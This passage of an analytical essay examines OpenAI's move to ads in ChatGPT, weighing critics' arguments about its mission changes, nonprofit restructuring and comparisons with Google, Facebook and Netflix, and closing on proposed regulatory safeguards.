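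Gioino quotes the company as saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is partly true. All six versions include the goal of benefiting humanity, but OpenAI dropped a clause describing a condition under which it would pursue that goal. Donors and employees may have cared about that condition.

Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, makes a similar point with a story about Ben, a vegan who lectures his friends for years about the harm that eating meat does to humanity. Then he orders a steak and explains that he has reconsidered. Ben may be sincere, and even right, but his friends would want to know what had changed his mind and would be less inclined to rely on his next principle.

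Mission alignment is the first of OpenAI's five principles for ads and the weakest safeguard among them. Almost any profitable business could help spread the benefits of AI if OpenAI spent the profits well, so the mission alone rules out very little. The promises to label ads and keep them out of answers are much easier to check.

OpenAI's broader commitments seem to be getting harder to check. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares the new principles OpenAI published in 2026 with its 2018 Charter, which repeatedly used "we will" and "we commit". According to the article, the new document has more suggestions for the technology industry as a whole and fewer commitments by OpenAI itself.

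### Ebrahim on safety and profit

Ebrahim's February 2026 article covers OpenAI's mission wording and restructuring but does not mention ads. He argues that by deleting both "safely" and the clause about financial return, OpenAI signalled that it now valued profit more than the safety of its products. At the time, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to psychological harm and deaths.

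He also doubts that the new structure will keep the company in check. All but one of the directors sat on both boards when he wrote, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. He thinks it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because neither organisation's mission mentions it.

The conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025 are the best answer to him. A safety committee on the Foundation's board can stop a product's release, and OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. These obligations are firmer than one adverb in a tax return, but they still depend on directors being willing to enforce them against a company they also run.

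The rule about safety probably does little to restrain advertising. Putting ads on the Go plan is a commercial decision, and in such decisions the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. An ad that exploited someone in a mental health crisis might count as a safety matter, but a gradual increase in the number of ads almost certainly would not.

Ebrahim prefers structures in which a charity keeps a majority stake. One of his examples is Health Net, a Californian health insurer that had to transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation when it became a for-profit company in 1992. The other is the Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation owned by the nonprofit Lenfest Institute. The Inquirer, like most newspapers, sells ads, so even the ownership he recommends would not have kept ads out of ChatGPT, though it would have sent more of the profits to charity.

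OpenAI could argue that ads benefit its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of the company. If ads made OpenAI $10 billion more valuable, the Foundation's stake would gain about $2.6 billion, which it could eventually give away. This is a real benefit, but the same argument would justify anything that made the company more valuable, including ads that were bad for users.

### Rich subscribers and a nonprofit ideal

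In January 2026, Tubefilter wrote that the plan Altman described at Harvard, with rich subscribers paying so that others could use ChatGPT for free, "played into OpenAI's nonprofit origins". It called the ads a troubling turn if Altman had meant it when he called advertising a last resort.

The plan sounds charitable, but it is also a common business model. Software and game companies often give away a basic version and rely on a small share of customers to pay for a better one, because free users sometimes become paying ones. Nothing in the answer Tubefilter quotes shows that Altman thought only a nonprofit would adopt such a plan.

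Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* reported that in the same May 2024 talk, Altman told the students he would start OpenAI as a for-profit company if he could go back to 2015. This counts against Tubefilter's reading, because his dislike of ads evidently didn't come from a belief that OpenAI should stay away from commerce.

However, Altman's preference does not settle what OpenAI owed to others. Donors gave money to a tax-exempt charity that said it did not need to earn a return, and they had no reason to expect that its co-founder would later wish it had been a company. His remark helps explain his own views on ads, but it is a much weaker defence of OpenAI.

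### Vara's familiar story

Vauhini Vara, who used to cover Facebook for the Wall Street Journal, published the longest argument linking ads to OpenAI's origins about eight months before the ads came out. It ran in the New York Times in 2025. George Magazine reposted it under its original title, *OpenAI Seems to Be Making a Very Familiar, Very Cynical Choice*. DT Next printed a shorter version, and the Catalan newspaper Ara carried another, credited to The New York Times, as *The danger of advertising in ChatGPT*.

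Vara was at Stanford in the early 2000s when a friend recommended Google to her as more ethical than earlier search engines. Its founders had warned that ads would bias a search engine towards advertisers. But they had taken $25 million from venture capitalists, who pressed them to hire a more experienced chief executive. They chose Eric Schmidt, and he hired Sheryl Sandberg to build an advertising programme.

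She then saw something similar at Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg told Stanford's student newspaper that he might sell ads one day but could put it off because the site was so cheap to run. By 2007 Facebook was preparing to use people's data and their friends' data to target ads, and Zuckerberg later hired Sandberg from Google. An economic downturn and a stock-market listing put more pressure on the company, which responded by collecting more data to sell more ads.

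Vara thought OpenAI was starting down the same path. It had announced that it would become a public benefit corporation and remove the limit on investors' returns. Friar had said that the change "gets us to an IPO-able event", meaning it would let OpenAI sell shares to the public. OpenAI's executives were also "gently floating" the idea of ads. Vara expected that OpenAI would use what people told ChatGPT to target its recommendations, and that Altman would say this was for users' benefit.

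Much of this has happened. OpenAI has introduced ads, uses conversations to choose them, says they are a way to widen access, and has filed a draft prospectus. It also put someone with advertising experience in charge. Kim writes that when Fidji Simo joined OpenAI, many people took it as a sign she would introduce ads as she had "at Facebook and Instacart". Sandberg had brought similar experience from Google to Facebook.

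Vara was less accurate in predicting that every competitor would follow once ChatGPT had ads, since Anthropic has kept them out of Claude. She also imagined commercial recommendations that drew on people's marriage troubles and office conflicts, but OpenAI keeps its ads outside ChatGPT's answers, and its rules exclude some of the most personal subjects.

The word "cynical" is harder to defend than the forecast. It implies that OpenAI's leaders never meant what they said, but in her history of Google, the founders may well have believed their own warning until their investors wanted a return. If financial pressure overcame good intentions at both companies, Altman could have been sincere at Harvard and still ended up selling ads. That would be more worrying, because replacing him with a more honest executive would not change the outcome.

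The nonprofit mattered because it had the power to refuse what investors wanted, and Google had no such charity above it. The founders designed OpenAI to be free of financial obligations, but it took on obligations to investors in 2019 and removed the limits on them in 2025. Vara's argument is strongest here, since OpenAI gradually gave up the protection that might have set it apart from Google.

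The New York Times essay also quotes Roger McNamee, a technology investor with close ties to the earlier companies who later became their critic. He thinks the danger is greater this time because AI companies hold so much data. Two later writers also compared OpenAI to Facebook. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, attributed the ads to financial pressure, and Hitzig, in *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, feared what the incentives would do over time.

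### How closely OpenAI resembles Google

Sergey Brin and Larry Page in 1998, and later Altman at Harvard, gave the same warning about incentives, and their companies began selling ads within a few years. Brin and Page also proposed a remedy, a search engine that academics would run in the open. OpenAI began with a similar idea for AI, as a nonprofit that would share its research. In both cases, the people who saw the problem initially thought a noncommercial institution could solve it, but later turned to a commercial one.

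*How Sam Altman learned to stop worrying and love advertising*, in the Australian magazine Arena, also cites Jeff Bezos, who once called advertising "the price you pay for having an unremarkable product". Amazon took in $69 billion from ads in 2025. The article jokes that Altman's complaints were the best sign that he was about to build an ad platform, because "this is what the candidates always say".

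The joke depends on which companies people remember. They quote Brin, Page and Bezos on advertising because their companies went on to sell so much of it, and a founder who disliked ads and never ran any makes a less interesting story. Wikipedia, for example, has kept ads off its pages for more than two decades, though it costs far less to run than ChatGPT. Three famous reversals show that a founder's dislike of ads is weak protection against them, but not how often that protection fails.

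OpenAI already had millions of paying customers when it turned to ads, whereas Google had no subscription business when it did the same. That makes OpenAI's choice harder to excuse. But free users cost OpenAI far more than they cost Google or Facebook, so it had less freedom to grow its free service first and seek income later.

*Ads, Incentives, and Destiny*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that how far a company can go with ads depends on how easily its customers can leave. Readers can drop a newspaper that becomes unpleasant to read, but people find it much harder to give up Google, so Google can treat them worse before they go. The essay places OpenAI closer to Google and warns that OpenAI could make ads look more like answers, or use its assistant Pulse to bring up subjects that attract expensive ads.

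Whether that is right depends on how attached people are to ChatGPT. Claude and Gemini can answer most of the same questions, and switching takes a few minutes. But ChatGPT remembers things about its users, and someone who has confided in it for two years would have to start again elsewhere. As that memory grows, OpenAI will be able to add ads that users dislike with less risk of losing them, so the growth of that memory is probably a better warning sign than anything in the company's mission statement.

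Altman has complained about Google's ads and has also recalled loving its search engine in earlier years. His remarks suggest that an ad-supported service can be very good for a long time before it declines. If so, ChatGPT's first year of ads will be weak evidence of what the service will be like in its tenth.

### Netflix, briefly

The comparison with Netflix is more favorable to OpenAI. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings opposed advertising for years and changed his position in 2022, after the company lost subscribers. Netflix put the ads in a new, cheaper plan and left its existing plans as they were. OpenAI did much the same with Go in the United States, but it also added ads to the free version of ChatGPT, which had never had them.

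Ads create a smaller conflict of interest for Netflix than for OpenAI. People ask ChatGPT which car to buy, while a film on Netflix stays the same whichever car company buys the commercial break. But Netflix later withdrew its cheapest plan without ads, so viewers who wanted to avoid them had to pay more. OpenAI has promised to keep offering ad-free paid plans, but not to keep one at $20.

### Rules that don't depend on the mission

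The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights discusses the ads but not the nonprofit or the restructuring. It sees the ads as part of a pattern that the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform first attracts users with a good service, then favours its business customers, and finally squeezes its users for more money. The centre thinks the pattern would do more damage in a chatbot, because people go to it for advice and emotional support.

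The centre's evidence comes mostly from other companies. It cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Facebook kept allowing fraudulent and harmful ads after learning about them. OpenAI can fairly reply that it should be judged on its own conduct, and that its ads are labelled and separate from the answers. The centre also doubted that any advertiser would be content with a labelled box. More than 100,000 advertisers have since tried ChatGPT ads, although OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents.

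The centre's proposals are more useful than its prediction. It wants regulators to require regular independent audits, ban companies from selling influence over a chatbot's answers, and make them separate the staff who optimise ads from those who train the model to serve users. The last rule would address the risk that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to favour advertisers.

Such rules would constrain OpenAI regardless of how it worded its mission, and would apply equally to Google, which has never been a charity. OpenAI would have to change little if it is already keeping its promises, though auditors would need access to information that AI companies guard closely.
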